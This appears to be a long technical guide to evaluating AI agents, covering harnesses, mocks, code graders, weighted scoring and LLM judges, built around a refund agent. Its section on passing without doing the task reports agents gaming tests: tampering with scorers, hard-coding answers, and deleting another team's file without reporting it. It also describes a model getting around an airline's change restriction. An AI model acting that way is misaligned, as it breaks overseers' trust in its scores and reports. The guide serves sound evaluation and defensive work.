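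Some environments take a lot of work to reset. Arize recounts that a startup with an agent for repairing server faults asked Buleandra for a shortcut, but there wasn't one. The startup needed a simulated server cluster with realistic data and reproducible faults, and a way to reset it to a known state.

Even a well-built harness will sometimes fail to complete a trial. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. The shop's harness should label such trials separately from the agent's failures and repeat them under the same rule for both versions. Somebody should still check these trials, because version B might be causing the crashes, for example by flooding the order database with requests.

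### Simulated customers, mocked tools and recorded responses

A test can't use real customers or move real money, so the harness replaces them with substitutes.

The language model that plays the customer gets a goal, some facts such as the order number and postcode, and instructions to reveal them only when the agent asks. Unlike a fixed script, a simulated customer can answer questions that the task's author didn't foresee. But it also adds randomness and can make mistakes. If it gives the wrong postcode, the identity check fails and the team may wrongly blame the agent. Real customers may also be less patient than the model, or less clear about what they want. The team can check for such differences by comparing simulated conversations with real ones. It should also record the simulator's model and prompt like any other setting.

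A *mock* is a software substitute that accepts the same requests as the original and returns preset answers. A mocked refund tool might always return "refund issued". It is fast and free, but it never times out or rejects a card, so it can't show how the agent handles those failures. A simple mock also doesn't record changes. If the agent looks up order 4471 after refunding it, a mocked lookup will still show that the order hasn't been refunded. A working copy of the database avoids that problem.

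A team can even mock the model. Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026), in *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, describe how engineers at BMW and Amazon Web Services did this for an agent that assists drivers. In one test, scripted responses take the agent through a greeting and a vehicle diagnosis. The real model then takes over when the customer asks for winter tires, and the test checks whether the agent books the right appointment. The script gets every trial to the same point, but the test can't show whether the real model would have handled those opening turns properly. Kohl and colleagues caution that a test that mocks all the interacting parts provides little evidence about whether the real ones work together. They report faster debugging and other benefits but have no measurements of them.

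A team can record a real model's responses and replay them later instead of writing a script. The recording includes quirks that a programmer wouldn't think to invent, such as a badly formatted tool call. But it's only valid while the scaffold sends the model the same text as before. Version B's new prompt changes the first request, so responses recorded from version A can't show how the model would respond to the new prompt. Recordings work better for checking changes in the scaffold, such as a new parser for tool calls.

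### How the surroundings change scores

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes tests from early 2026 of how much a score can depend on the machine. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six different limits on computing resources, keeping the Claude model, scaffold and tasks the same. The strictest setting killed a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended allocation, and the loosest had no cap.

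The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without a resource cap than under the strictest setting. Anthropic found two separate causes. Between the strictest setting and three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the success rate barely moved because most of the crashed trials would have failed anyway. Above that point, infrastructure errors fell by only another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost 4 points because agents were now solving tasks with methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. On one statistics task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of data-analysis packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they have written any code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory.

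The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 tasks with ten trials each, increasing the memory fivefold raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, perhaps because its service responds more slowly when it is busy, but it hasn't measured this. Anthropic advises skepticism about leads of less than 3 points on public leaderboards unless the setups are documented and match.

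Equal limits can still favor one version, even though a refund agent uses little memory and the shop runs A and B on the same machines. If B reads the policy more carefully and takes longer, a 120-second limit will turn more of B's passes into failures than A's. The team should use the limits the agent will have in production and count how many trials of each version hit them.

### A nine-point gain from a harness bug

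A defect in the harness can favor one version even when both run under identical conditions. In the talk that Arize reports, Buleandra described testing two models on tasks for an AI data analyst. The newer model scored nine points higher. Before reporting the gain to Anthropic's researchers, Buleandra read the transcripts and noticed that the newer model often added LIMIT clauses to its database queries, which cap the number of rows returned. This is a reasonable way to keep results manageable, but here it also happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After Buleandra repaired the defect, much of the gain disappeared.

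Arize doesn't say what the defect was or how many of the nine points remained. It also sells software for inspecting transcripts, so the story suits its business. Still, the mechanism is easy to reproduce. If a harness mishandled any result longer than 1,000 rows, it would lower the score of a model that requested whole tables but not of one that requested the first 100 rows. Running the suite again wouldn't reveal the problem, because the newer model would win again for the same reason.

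### Telling model failures from scaffold failures

When a trial fails, the transcript often shows which part of the agent was at fault. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 4471 and the agent refunds order 4417. If the model called the refund tool with 4417, the model made the mistake. If the model called it with 4471 but the tool received 4417, the scaffold made the mistake. A less obvious cause is that the scaffold cut out the order number when it shortened the conversation to save space, so the model had to guess. The harness therefore saves the exact text that the model received.

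For whole suites, the most direct method is to run every model in every scaffold. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four models in each of four scaffolds on the same tasks, four times each. On 45 SWE-bench tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 by 36.1% to 30.6% in the scaffold Codex CLI, but MiniMax won by 62.8% to 32.2% in OpenCode. The first lead is small for 45 tasks and could be luck, but luck is a much less likely explanation for MiniMax's 32-point jump between scaffolds. Testing the two models in only one scaffold would have shown little about how they compare in the other.

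Zhang and colleagues also measured how often a run ended normally and left something to grade, whether or not the answer was right. A low rate points to crashes, timeouts or a faulty handover to the grader. But a high rate doesn't show that the scaffold works well. On ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day workflows, the model Kimi K2.7 ended every run normally in Codex CLI but averaged only 12.0 points out of 100. In DeepAgents it ended just 53% of runs normally and averaged 58.7. In 6.8% of the Codex CLI runs and none of the DeepAgents runs, the model decided to act but then produced neither an action nor a message. These runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, though, so the lapses explain little of the gap in scores.

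The shop can do a small version of this experiment. Suppose it later replaces both the model and the scaffold, and the suite score rises from 75% to 84%. It then runs the two missing combinations:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 75% | 76% |
| New model | 74% | 84% |

The new model alone loses a point and the new scaffold alone gains one, and either change could be due to chance. Together they gain nine points, all from the interaction between them (84 − 74 − 76 + 75 = 9). Perhaps the new scaffold presents tool results in a format that only the new model handles well. If the team had tested only the two complete versions, it might have credited the new model with the gain and later used it with the old scaffold in another product.

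### Testing the scaffold's own code

Programmers can test much of the scaffold without a real model by giving the scaffold scripted responses and checking what it does with them. Kohl and colleagues run these quick, cheap tests first and go on to full conversations only if the tests pass.

In practice, the tests are often thin. Xiong and colleagues found that developers' tests executed 44% of the model-dependent lines in ten open-source agents. They also measured how well those tests detect faults, using *mutation testing*, in which a tool makes many copies of a program and puts one small fault in each. A test catches a faulty copy, called a mutant, if it passes on the original and fails on the copy. The *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests catch.

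For example, the shop's scaffold might contain a rule against refunding an order twice:

```
original:  if refunds_issued < 1:   allow the refund
mutant:    if refunds_issued <= 1:  allow the refund
```

A test with no earlier refund executes this line and passes on both programs, so it counts toward coverage but misses the fault. Only a test in which the shop has already refunded the order once catches it.

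The average mutation score across the ten agents was 33.6%, with scores ranging from 3.6% to 70.9%. Kimi Code scored highest; its tests executed 92.8% of the model-dependent lines but missed 29% of the mutants. Some mutants don't change what a program does, so even excellent tests may score below 100%, but that is unlikely to explain such a low average.

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, which uses a language model to write tests for this kind of code. It found 122 bugs in the latest versions of the agents, and developers have confirmed 69 of them. It also caught 43 of 250 past bugs in the agents, while the best existing test generator caught 2.

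## Scoring with code

A grader can be ordinary code if the criteria for success are exact enough. Anthropic recommends code wherever possible, because it is fast and cheap and gives the same trial the same verdict every time. But code applies its rule literally, so it makes mistakes that a person wouldn't. It can fail a trial that succeeded (a *false failure*) or pass one that didn't (a *false pass*).

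Either kind of grading error can distort a comparison. If a version actually succeeds in a share p of its trials, and the graders fail a share f of the successes and pass a share q of the failures, the measured score is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)q. Suppose versions A and B both actually succeed on 75% of the shop's tasks, and the graders make no mistakes about A but pass one in five of B's failures. A then scores 75% and B scores 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 80%, which is the lead the shop measured. Adding more tasks of the same kind wouldn't remove that error.

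### Six kinds of grader

Text matching compares the agent's reply with an expected string. An exact match suits a prompt that sorts tickets into three categories, but it will fail "Hardware." because of the period unless the code strips punctuation first. Longer replies need an approximate match, such as a search for a pattern. A search for "$48" wrongly fails a reply that says "48 dollars" and wrongly passes "I can't refund the $48". Similarity scores can mislead in the same ways. "Your refund has been issued" and "Your refund has not been issued" are 87% similar because they differ by 4 characters out of 31. A correct reply in different words could score far lower.

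A schema check tests whether structured output, such as the text a model writes to call a tool, has the required fields with the right types and permitted values. For a refund call, it might require a whole-number order ID and a positive amount. This catches a missing field, but a call to refund $480 on order 4471 passes even if the order or amount is wrong. Strict types can also cause false failures, for example if the agent sends the amount in quotation marks and the payment system would have accepted it.

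If the agent's product is code, the grader can run unit tests on it. SWE-bench requires the tests for the reported bug to pass and the tests that passed before to keep passing. *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), a 200-task benchmark in which agents look for bugs in interactive software, reports the two results separately. The best of its 15 agents passed 59.0% of the tasks. Nearly all failures came from the test of the target behavior, while the agents kept existing features working in at least 97.5% of tasks. The combined score alone wouldn't show that agents were missing bugs rather than breaking existing features. Tests check only the behavior they exercise, as the lax tests in SWE-Bench Pro showed, and human maintainers reject some code that passes every test.

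A final-state check examines the environment after the trial, which for the shop means the database. The strict form requires the whole state to match an expected one. Zhang and colleagues describe one benchmark, LOCA-Bench, that scores an exact match as 1 and anything else as 0. The strict form catches side effects, such as a second order that the agent canceled by mistake, but it also fails an agent for adding a harmless note to the customer's file. The looser form checks only chosen facts, such as a single refund of $48, so it allows the note but misses the canceled order. In both forms, the expected state can itself be wrong. According to Princeton's leaderboard page *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks have known faults in grading or specification. Some answer keys include flight cancellations that the policy forbids, according to the companion page *τ-bench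 (airline, clean)*.

A check on tool calls searches the transcript for calls that the agent must or must not make. Anthropic's example refund task requires an identity check, a refund of at most $100 and a confirmation. If these requirements were used as a plain checklist for refund-017, a $100 refund for the $48 kettle would pass. So would an identity check that found no match or came after the refund. The shop's own grader is stricter because it requires the identity check to succeed before the refund.

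Tool calls that change state are the most worth checking. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) analyzed where agents' runs on τ-bench went wrong and found that each additional deviation in a state-changing action cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and up to 96% on retail tasks. A 92% cut would lower an agent's chance of success from 75% (odds of 3 to 1) to about 19%. Part of this effect is due to τ-bench's grading method, which checks the final database, and only state-changing calls can alter that database.

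A simple count is enough to check limits on steps, time or cost. Anthropic's example fails any conversation of more than 10 turns but only records tokens and response times. A hard limit can fail an agent that is patient with a customer who can't find the order number. In *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026), GPT-5 was the slowest of three models run on τ-bench, averaging 124 seconds on retail tasks and 147 on airline tasks, but also the most successful. The shop's limit of 120 seconds would have stopped many of those trials. Time is still worth reporting next to the score. On *SWEeper-Bench*, two agents with pass rates of 59.0% and 57.5% averaged 12 and 102 minutes per task, respectively.

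### Combining the checks for one refund

Suppose version B receives the message about the cracked kettle, looks up the order, reads the policy and refunds $48 at once. Its reply states the amount and the arrival date, and the conversation takes four turns. B never finds out who is asking. The harness applies five checks, with text matches standing in for the LLM judge:

| Check | Input | Weight | Result |
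|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one refund, of $48, on order 4471 | database | 0.40 | pass |
| Identity check succeeded before any refund | transcript | 0.20 | fail |
| Reply states the amount | reply | 0.15 | pass |
| Reply says when the money will arrive | reply | 0.15 | pass |
| At most 10 turns | transcript | 0.10 | pass |

If every check must pass, B's trial correctly fails. Weighted scoring adds up the weights of the checks that passed and compares the total with a threshold, say 0.75. B's trial then scores 0.80 and passes, even though the shop may have sent $48 to a stranger.

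A third method makes some checks required and gives partial credit for the rest. The score is R × Σ wᵢgᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of check i, gᵢ is 1 if the check passes and 0 if it fails, and R is 1 only if the trial meets every requirement. The shop sets one requirement, that no refund happens without a successful identity check first. The three methods treat five possible trials as follows:

| Trial | All must pass | Weighted sum | Requirement plus partial credit |
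|---|---|---|---|
| Everything right | pass | 1.00, pass | 1.00 |
| Right refund, no identity check | fail | 0.80, pass | 0 |
| Right refund after identity check, but reply omits amount and date | fail | 0.70, fail | 0.70 |
| Identity check, but no refund, amount or date | fail | 0.30, fail | 0.30 |
| Agent stops without replying | fail | 0.10, fail | 0.10 |

The weighted sum ranks the unauthorized refund above a proper refund with a terse reply. The team could prevent the unauthorized refund from passing by giving the identity check a weight above 0.25, since no trial could then reach 0.75 without it. An average over the suite could still hide the problem. If B skips the identity check on 10 more tasks than A does but states the arrival date on 20 more, the original weights change its total by −10 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.15 = +1. B's average over the 200 tasks is then slightly higher than A's, even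 though B is easier to defraud.

The all-or-nothing method avoids this, but it gives the last four trials the same result. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but doesn't issue the refund is meaningfully better than one that fails immediately. Benchmarks often give no partial credit. Zhang and colleagues note that Terminal-Bench 2 counts a run as a success only if it earns full credit, and that VitaBench ignores partial progress. The shop can keep both numbers, using the pass rate to compare versions and the partial scores to find where trials fail. It should also check for unearned credit, such as the 0.10 given here for a short conversation that never took place.

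### Grading the result or the path

The database check grades the result of the trial, and the identity check grades part of the path. Anthropic advises teams to grade what the agent produced wherever they can. It has found tests that require a particular sequence of tool calls too rigid, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't anticipate. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by two Google engineers, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), instead recommends testing intermediate behavior, because a benchmark score can move by a few points without showing why. Its sample test asks an agent about the weather in Mountain View and passes only if the agent calls the web search tool. A check on the answer alone would also pass an agent that guessed correctly.

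The disagreement is mostly about which steps to check. Anthropic's own refund example requires three tool calls. Mullen and Gunderman advise against rigid sequences on complex tasks, where the agent may take an unexpected but correct route. They describe their tests as a complement to full-length evaluations.

A refund involves looking up the order, reading the policy, checking identity and issuing the money. These four steps can happen in 24 sequences, and a test for one fixed sequence rejects the other 23. One of those 23 checks identity before looking up the order, which is arguably safer. A test that only requires the refund to come last accepts all six sensible sequences. So the shop should check a step if the policy requires it or if skipping it can't be detected from the final state. It can also check a step to diagnose a known fault, such as an agent that forgets to read the policy,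 though that result may belong in a separate report. When any route to the right result is acceptable, as in most coding tasks, grading the result is enough.

Cao and colleagues measured how often agents reach a good result in an unacceptable way. They recounted τ-bench successes, keeping only trials that also met six conditions: the agent followed the policy, described it accurately, did what it said it had done, reported data correctly, respected the customer's wishes and answered every question. Each condition is scored 0 or 1 and multiplied into the result, so a single violation fails the trial. On the retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 79% to 58%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 61% to 27% and Mistral-Large-3's from 68% to 16%, which put Mistral behind Kimi. Across both domains, between 27% and 78% of a model's apparent successes involved a violation.

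Those figures depend on an LLM judge, GPT-5, which was also one of the three models under test. The researchers reviewed all 131 airline successes it flagged and agreed with it on about 94% to 95%, but that review couldn't find violations the judge had missed. They also acknowledge that their rule treats every violation as equally serious. For the shop, a slightly misquoted policy would count as much as a refund to a stranger, which is a good reason to keep the list of required checks short.

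### Correct work marked wrong

The CORE-Bench corrections show that a careful grader can still fail good work. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, by the benchmark's maintainers, breaks down Claude Opus 4.5's gain from 42% to 95%. Replacing their scaffold with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, raised the score to 78%, and correcting the benchmark raised it to 95%. Claude Opus 4.1, however, scored almost 10 points lower with the new scaffold.

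The maintainers had run each paper's code three times by hand and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the next result 95% of the time. With three runs, the standard interval is the mean plus or minus 4.97 standard deviations. If all three runs gave the same number, the standard deviation was zero and only that exact number passed. A correct answer rounded to 96.12 would then fail, which a fixed tolerance for rounding would have prevented. The maintainers regraded eight tasks, including the ambiguous ones, and removed one that needed a dataset no longer online. These faults were much less apparent when they built the benchmark, because the best agents then scored only about 20%.

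METR is a research group that measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Anthropic reports that several of METR's tasks told agents to reach a stated score, but the grader required them to exceed it, which is the difference between `>=` and `>` in code. Models such as Claude that followed the instructions lost credit, while models that ignored the stated goal did better, so the error changed how models compared with each other. METR later revised its suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), removing 15 tasks and updating 53, generally because a description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring had errors.

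The flight-booking task is harder to settle. The airline didn't allow changes to basic economy tickets, so the benchmark expected a refusal. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that passengers could still change their cabin class, so it upgraded the ticket and then changed the flight. Anthropic sides with its model, but an airline might object that the agent got around a restriction the airline meant to enforce. The written policy allows either reading, so changing the grader alone can't fix the task. The airline has to decide whether the upgrade route is acceptable and state its decision in the policy.

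### Passing without doing the task

An agent can also pass a grader without doing the work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents chances to skip verification steps, infer answers from information stored near the task, or tamper with the functions that score them. The 13 models tested took such shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of cases, depending on the model. The refund agent could similarly pass two of the five checks without issuing a refund by ending every reply with "$48, within 5 business days".

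Reward hacking rates vary widely between models. In December 2026 the AI security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests, which covers 20 models on reward hacking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had a rate of 62.8%, and that OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. A grader that measured only free space would have passed this run.

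These rates come from scenarios built to measure cheating, so they don't predict how often a model will cheat on a refund suite. Instructions also affect how often models cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, 94% cheated, which is another reason to delete all traces of earlier trials.

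Cheating can account for much of a score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark and found an average pass rate of 41.5%, or 26.1% after excluding passes that involved cheating. Explicit warnings in the prompt reduced the cheating but didn't end it. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations.

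The basic protection against cheating is to store graders and answers where the agent can't read or change them, and to check the environment directly instead of trusting the agent's account. Some teams also use hidden tests, but these may add less than expected. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems on which they could easily cheat by editing the tests or hard-coding the expected answers. Hidden tests improved detection only minimally, while an LLM judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR flags suspicious runs with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people then review the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores.

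### Testing the graders

A team can test a grader like any other program, by giving it trials with known verdicts. Besides the reference solution for refund-017, the shop can write short scripts that play the agent badly, or well in an unusual way:

| Scripted trial | Right verdict | Grader fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Stops without replying | fail | Credit for an unchanged database or a short conversation |
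| Recites the order record and the whole policy, refunds nothing | fail | Text match finds the amount and date by accident |
| Refunds $480 | fail | Grader checks that a refund exists but not its amount |
| Refunds $48 after an identity check that found no match | fail | Grader looks for the call but not its result |
| Checks identity before looking up the order | pass | Grader demands a fixed sequence |
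| Writes "forty-eight dollars" | pass | Grader searches for "$48" |

The script that recites everything is based on an agent that Zhu and colleagues tried on τ-bench. It output all the data it had and passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, compared with 38% and 6% for the do-nothing agent. It could pass more because some tasks require only a trivial piece of text, such as "4", which is bound to appear in a large enough output. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents that carry out long tasks, reports that flaws in task setup and scoring can misstate performance by up to 100% in relative terms, and that a checklist for finding them reduced overestimation on one complex benchmark by 33%.

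When someone finds a real trial with the wrong verdict, the team can save its transcript and final database along with the correct verdict. Code graders read only the transcript and database, so the team can rerun a grader on all the saved trials after every edit to it without calling a model.

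## Scoring with a language model

Code can confirm that the database holds one refund of $48, but it can't reliably tell whether a reply gives the right reason for a refusal or leaves the customer confused. The shop uses an LLM judge for those criteria. The harness puts the grading instructions and the material to be graded into one prompt, sends it to a language model, and extracts a verdict from the model's answer. If that material is only the final reply, the judge can't check whether the agent read the policy.

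Zheng and colleagues made the method popular in 2023 with MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions on which GPT-4's preferences agreed with people's more than 80% of the time. They also found that verdicts depended on the order of the answers, their length and which model had written them. Studies from 2025 and 2026 still find all three effects, though their size varies a lot between judges.

A harness can also fail to extract the verdict from a judge's output. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) tested twelve judges on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Only 76.9% of the judges' outputs followed the requested format. A more tolerant parser recovered 90.5% of the verdicts, but only 63% to 74% for three small models. If a harness counts a missing verdict as a failed trial, the judge's mistake lowers the agent's score.

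### Forms of judging

| Form | What the judge receives | What it returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric | One output and written criteria | Yes or no for each criterion, or a score | Misses whatever the criteria leave out |
| Reference comparison | One output and a correct answer | Whether the two agree | Repeats any mistake in the reference |
| Pairwise choice | Two outputs for the same task | The better one, or a tie | The winner may still be unacceptable |
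| Panel | Any of the above, sent to several judges | A majority vote or an average | Judges often make the same mistakes |

For refund-018, where the kettle arrived 41 days ago, the reference answer could be that the policy covers damaged goods for only 30 days. The judge can then accept any wording that gives this reason. Pairwise choice needs no reference and can detect differences too small to change a score, but it can also exaggerate them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models judge pairs of good answers to 29 questions. When the models scored each answer separately, the average gap within a pair was only 0.19 points out of 10 for one model and 0.36 for the other. They still regularly picked a winner when they saw the answers side by side.

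Panels of judges help less than their size suggests. On Mikhailov and colleagues' 0-to-100 measure, which gives wins, losses and ties equal weight, the best single judge scored 49.4 and a majority vote of the top five scored 48.9. On 8.9% of the comparisons, all five agreed on a verdict that the human label contradicted. Some of these disagreements may be matters of taste, since only one annotator labeled each pair before a reviewer checked it. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites an experiment in which three inexpensive judges repeated nearly all of the most confident errors made by another judge, JEV. The paper studies a different arrangement, which saves money by accepting a cheap judge's confident verdicts and sending only the uncertain ones to a stronger model, but this lets the cheap judge's confident errors through.

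### A rubric for the refund agent

The shop's rubric for approved refunds might look like this:

In revision 3 of the refund-reply judge, a language model receives the customer's messages, the agent's replies, the tool results and the refund policy. It answers YES, NO or UNKNOWN to each question and quotes the words that decided its answer.

1. amount:     Does the reply state the amount refunded?
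2. timing:     Does it give a date or number of days for the money to arrive?
               "Soon" and "shortly" count as NO.
3. grounding:  Does the policy text support every claim about the policy?
4. next step:  Does the reply make clear whether the customer must do anything?

UNKNOWN: the material doesn't contain what you need to decide.
Ignore length and formatting.

pass: all YES     fail: any NO     otherwise: a person decides
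```

Anthropic recommends the "unknown" option because a judge without enough information may otherwise make up a verdict. The harness shouldn't simply drop trials marked "unknown". If B's replies are vaguer than A's and produce more unknowns, dropping them would remove some of B's worst work from its score.

According to *RubricArmor* (2026), a rubric can let a wrong answer pass by omitting an essential criterion or by stating one too vaguely. Without question 3, a reply that gives the right amount and date but invents a restocking fee would pass. If question 2 asked only whether the reply "mentions timing", a reply that said "soon" would satisfy it.

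A precise rubric has no effect if the judge model doesn't apply it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 medical conversations in which the researchers reversed the meaning of a criterion and changed nothing else. The verdict should have reversed too, but it did in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A language model wrote the reversed criteria, so a few may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain most of the failures. The shop can run the same test by changing question 2 to "Does the reply omit the arrival time?"

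Anthropic also suggests a separate judge for each criterion but gives no measurements. Mikhailov and colleagues found that separate calls lowered the average score by 0.2 points when judges gave only verdicts and by 3.0 points when they also had to explain them. Separate calls let a team revise one question without affecting the others, but the team would need to test on its own transcripts whether they make the verdicts more accurate.

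### Known errors and their sizes

The order in which two answers appear affects which one a judge model picks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. They showed each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. The actual rate differed from half by as little as 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and as much as 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, found almost no order bias in five judges, but the test used two identical answers, which are easy to call a tie. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the answers swapped the second time, and record a tie if the verdicts disagree.

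Some judges may favor longer answers only when the difference in length is large. Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with people on the same pairs of answers. On overall quality, judges chose the longer answer 9.1 percentage points more often than people did when it was at least twice as long, and about equally often when the lengths were within 25% of each other. Soumik padded answers to about 2.8 times their length. Llama 3.3 70B chose the padded version 44 points more often than the original, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 12 points less often. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge, but a correlation across all pairs could easily miss an effect limited to large differences. The shop should therefore check how much longer B's replies are than A's.

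Formatting had a larger effect than length or order in Soumik's tests. When the judges compared the same content in markdown (headings, bullets and bold type) and in plain prose, their preference for markdown ranged from 0.10 for GPT-4o to 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. An instruction to use bullet points could raise version B's score without making its replies more helpful.

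Judges also favor their own writing. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other judges ranked it. All eight models did this, and the bias appeared both with and without a rubric.

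Objective criteria don't remove a model's bias toward its own output. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models to judge whether code would pass particular unit tests. When the code failed, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models. These errors were rare, since GPT-5 was right about 97% of the tests overall. On a medical benchmark with subjective criteria, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. In a separate comparison on instruction-following tasks, the bias was much worse in pairwise choice than in rubric or direct scoring, and a five-model panel reduced it without eliminating it. The shop's versions A and B run on the same model, so this bias is less of a concern until the shop tests a new one. It should then use a judge from a different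 model family than either candidate.

Confident wording can also sway a judge. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one candidate sound more assertive moved verdicts toward it by 4 to 11 percentage points with the baseline prompt. One alternative prompting method cut the shift to 2 points at most, and another raised it to between 8 and 14. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash reviewed 504 scientific papers. All three penalized added hedging, but added emphasis did not reliably raise scores. A penalty for hedging could hurt an honest support agent, because "the money should arrive within 5 business days" is more accurate than "will arrive" if banks are sometimes late.

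A language model's verdicts can change between runs. Yagubyan repeated each comparison 50 times and found that 13.6% of verdicts, on average, differed from the majority for that question. It took 11 repeats for a majority vote to match the 50-run result 95% of the time. The pairs were deliberately close and the order varied between runs, so a judge scoring clear-cut cases against a rubric should be more consistent. Rewording the judge's prompt without changing its meaning also reversed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested.

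Rerunning a judge doesn't correct a consistent bias. Qwen 3 8B had the worst order bias in Norman and colleagues' study but gave nearly identical verdicts when they reran it, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. A judge's explanations don't show whether its verdict is right, either. Mikhailov and colleagues gave people only the explanations to read. When the judge's verdict was wrong, the explanations argued coherently for the wrong answer, and readers could identify that verdict from 87% of them and the correct one from 2%.

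Better instructions help some judges. Soumik combined swapped orders, a rubric and step-by-step reasoning, which raised agreement with people by 11.5 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were small enough to be due to chance. The highest agreement in any setup was 71.0%.

### Checking the judge against experts

A judge's results elsewhere are a weak guide to how it will do on refunds. In Norman and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, and twentieth on JudgeBench, where answers are objectively right or wrong. The shop therefore has to check its judge on its own transcripts:

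1. The team draws 150 transcripts at random from each version. It includes both versions because the judge may make different mistakes on each.
2. Two support managers label every transcript independently, using the same rubric. They don't see the judge's verdicts or which version wrote the replies.
3. The team measures how often the managers agree. Where they don't, they discuss the case and settle on a label, and the team clarifies the rubric if it was ambiguous.
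4. The team sets aside 100 transcripts from each version as a test part. It uses the other 50 to improve the judge's prompt, for example by adding a borderline reply with the correct verdict.
5. When the prompt is finished, the team freezes it, runs the judge on the test part and reports the errors separately for A and B.

The split prevents the team from choosing a prompt that happens to suit the test transcripts. Mikhailov and colleagues chose their judges' prompts using the same comparisons they reported results on, and they list this as a limitation of the study.

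Two rates describe the judge's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad replies that it fails. Specificity is harder to measure because bad replies are scarcer. If 20 of the 100 test transcripts from one version are bad and the judge fails 16 of them, its specificity is 80%, with a margin of error of about 17 points. Reliably distinguishing 80% specificity from 60% takes about 80 bad replies from each version. The team can look for more bad replies among customer complaints, but not among replies that the judge has already failed, because adding those would inflate its measured specificity.

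### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose the managers pass 90 of 100 transcripts. A judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time but catches none of the 10 bad replies. A judge that passes 87 of the 90 good replies and fails 5 of the 10 bad ones is far more useful, yet it agrees with the managers only 92% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

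κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two raters assigned passes and fails at random, each at their usual rates. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement. The second judge passes 92 transcripts in total, so pₑ = 0.90 × 0.92 + 0.10 × 0.08 = 0.836, and κ = (0.92 − 0.836) / 0.164 = 0.51. For the judge that passes everything, pₑ is 0.90 and κ is 0.

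Norman and colleagues report that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a κ of only about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can't explain all of it. If chance agreement is one third, as they assume for three equally common labels, 85% agreement corresponds to a κ of 0.78. The 85% figure also leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the gap.

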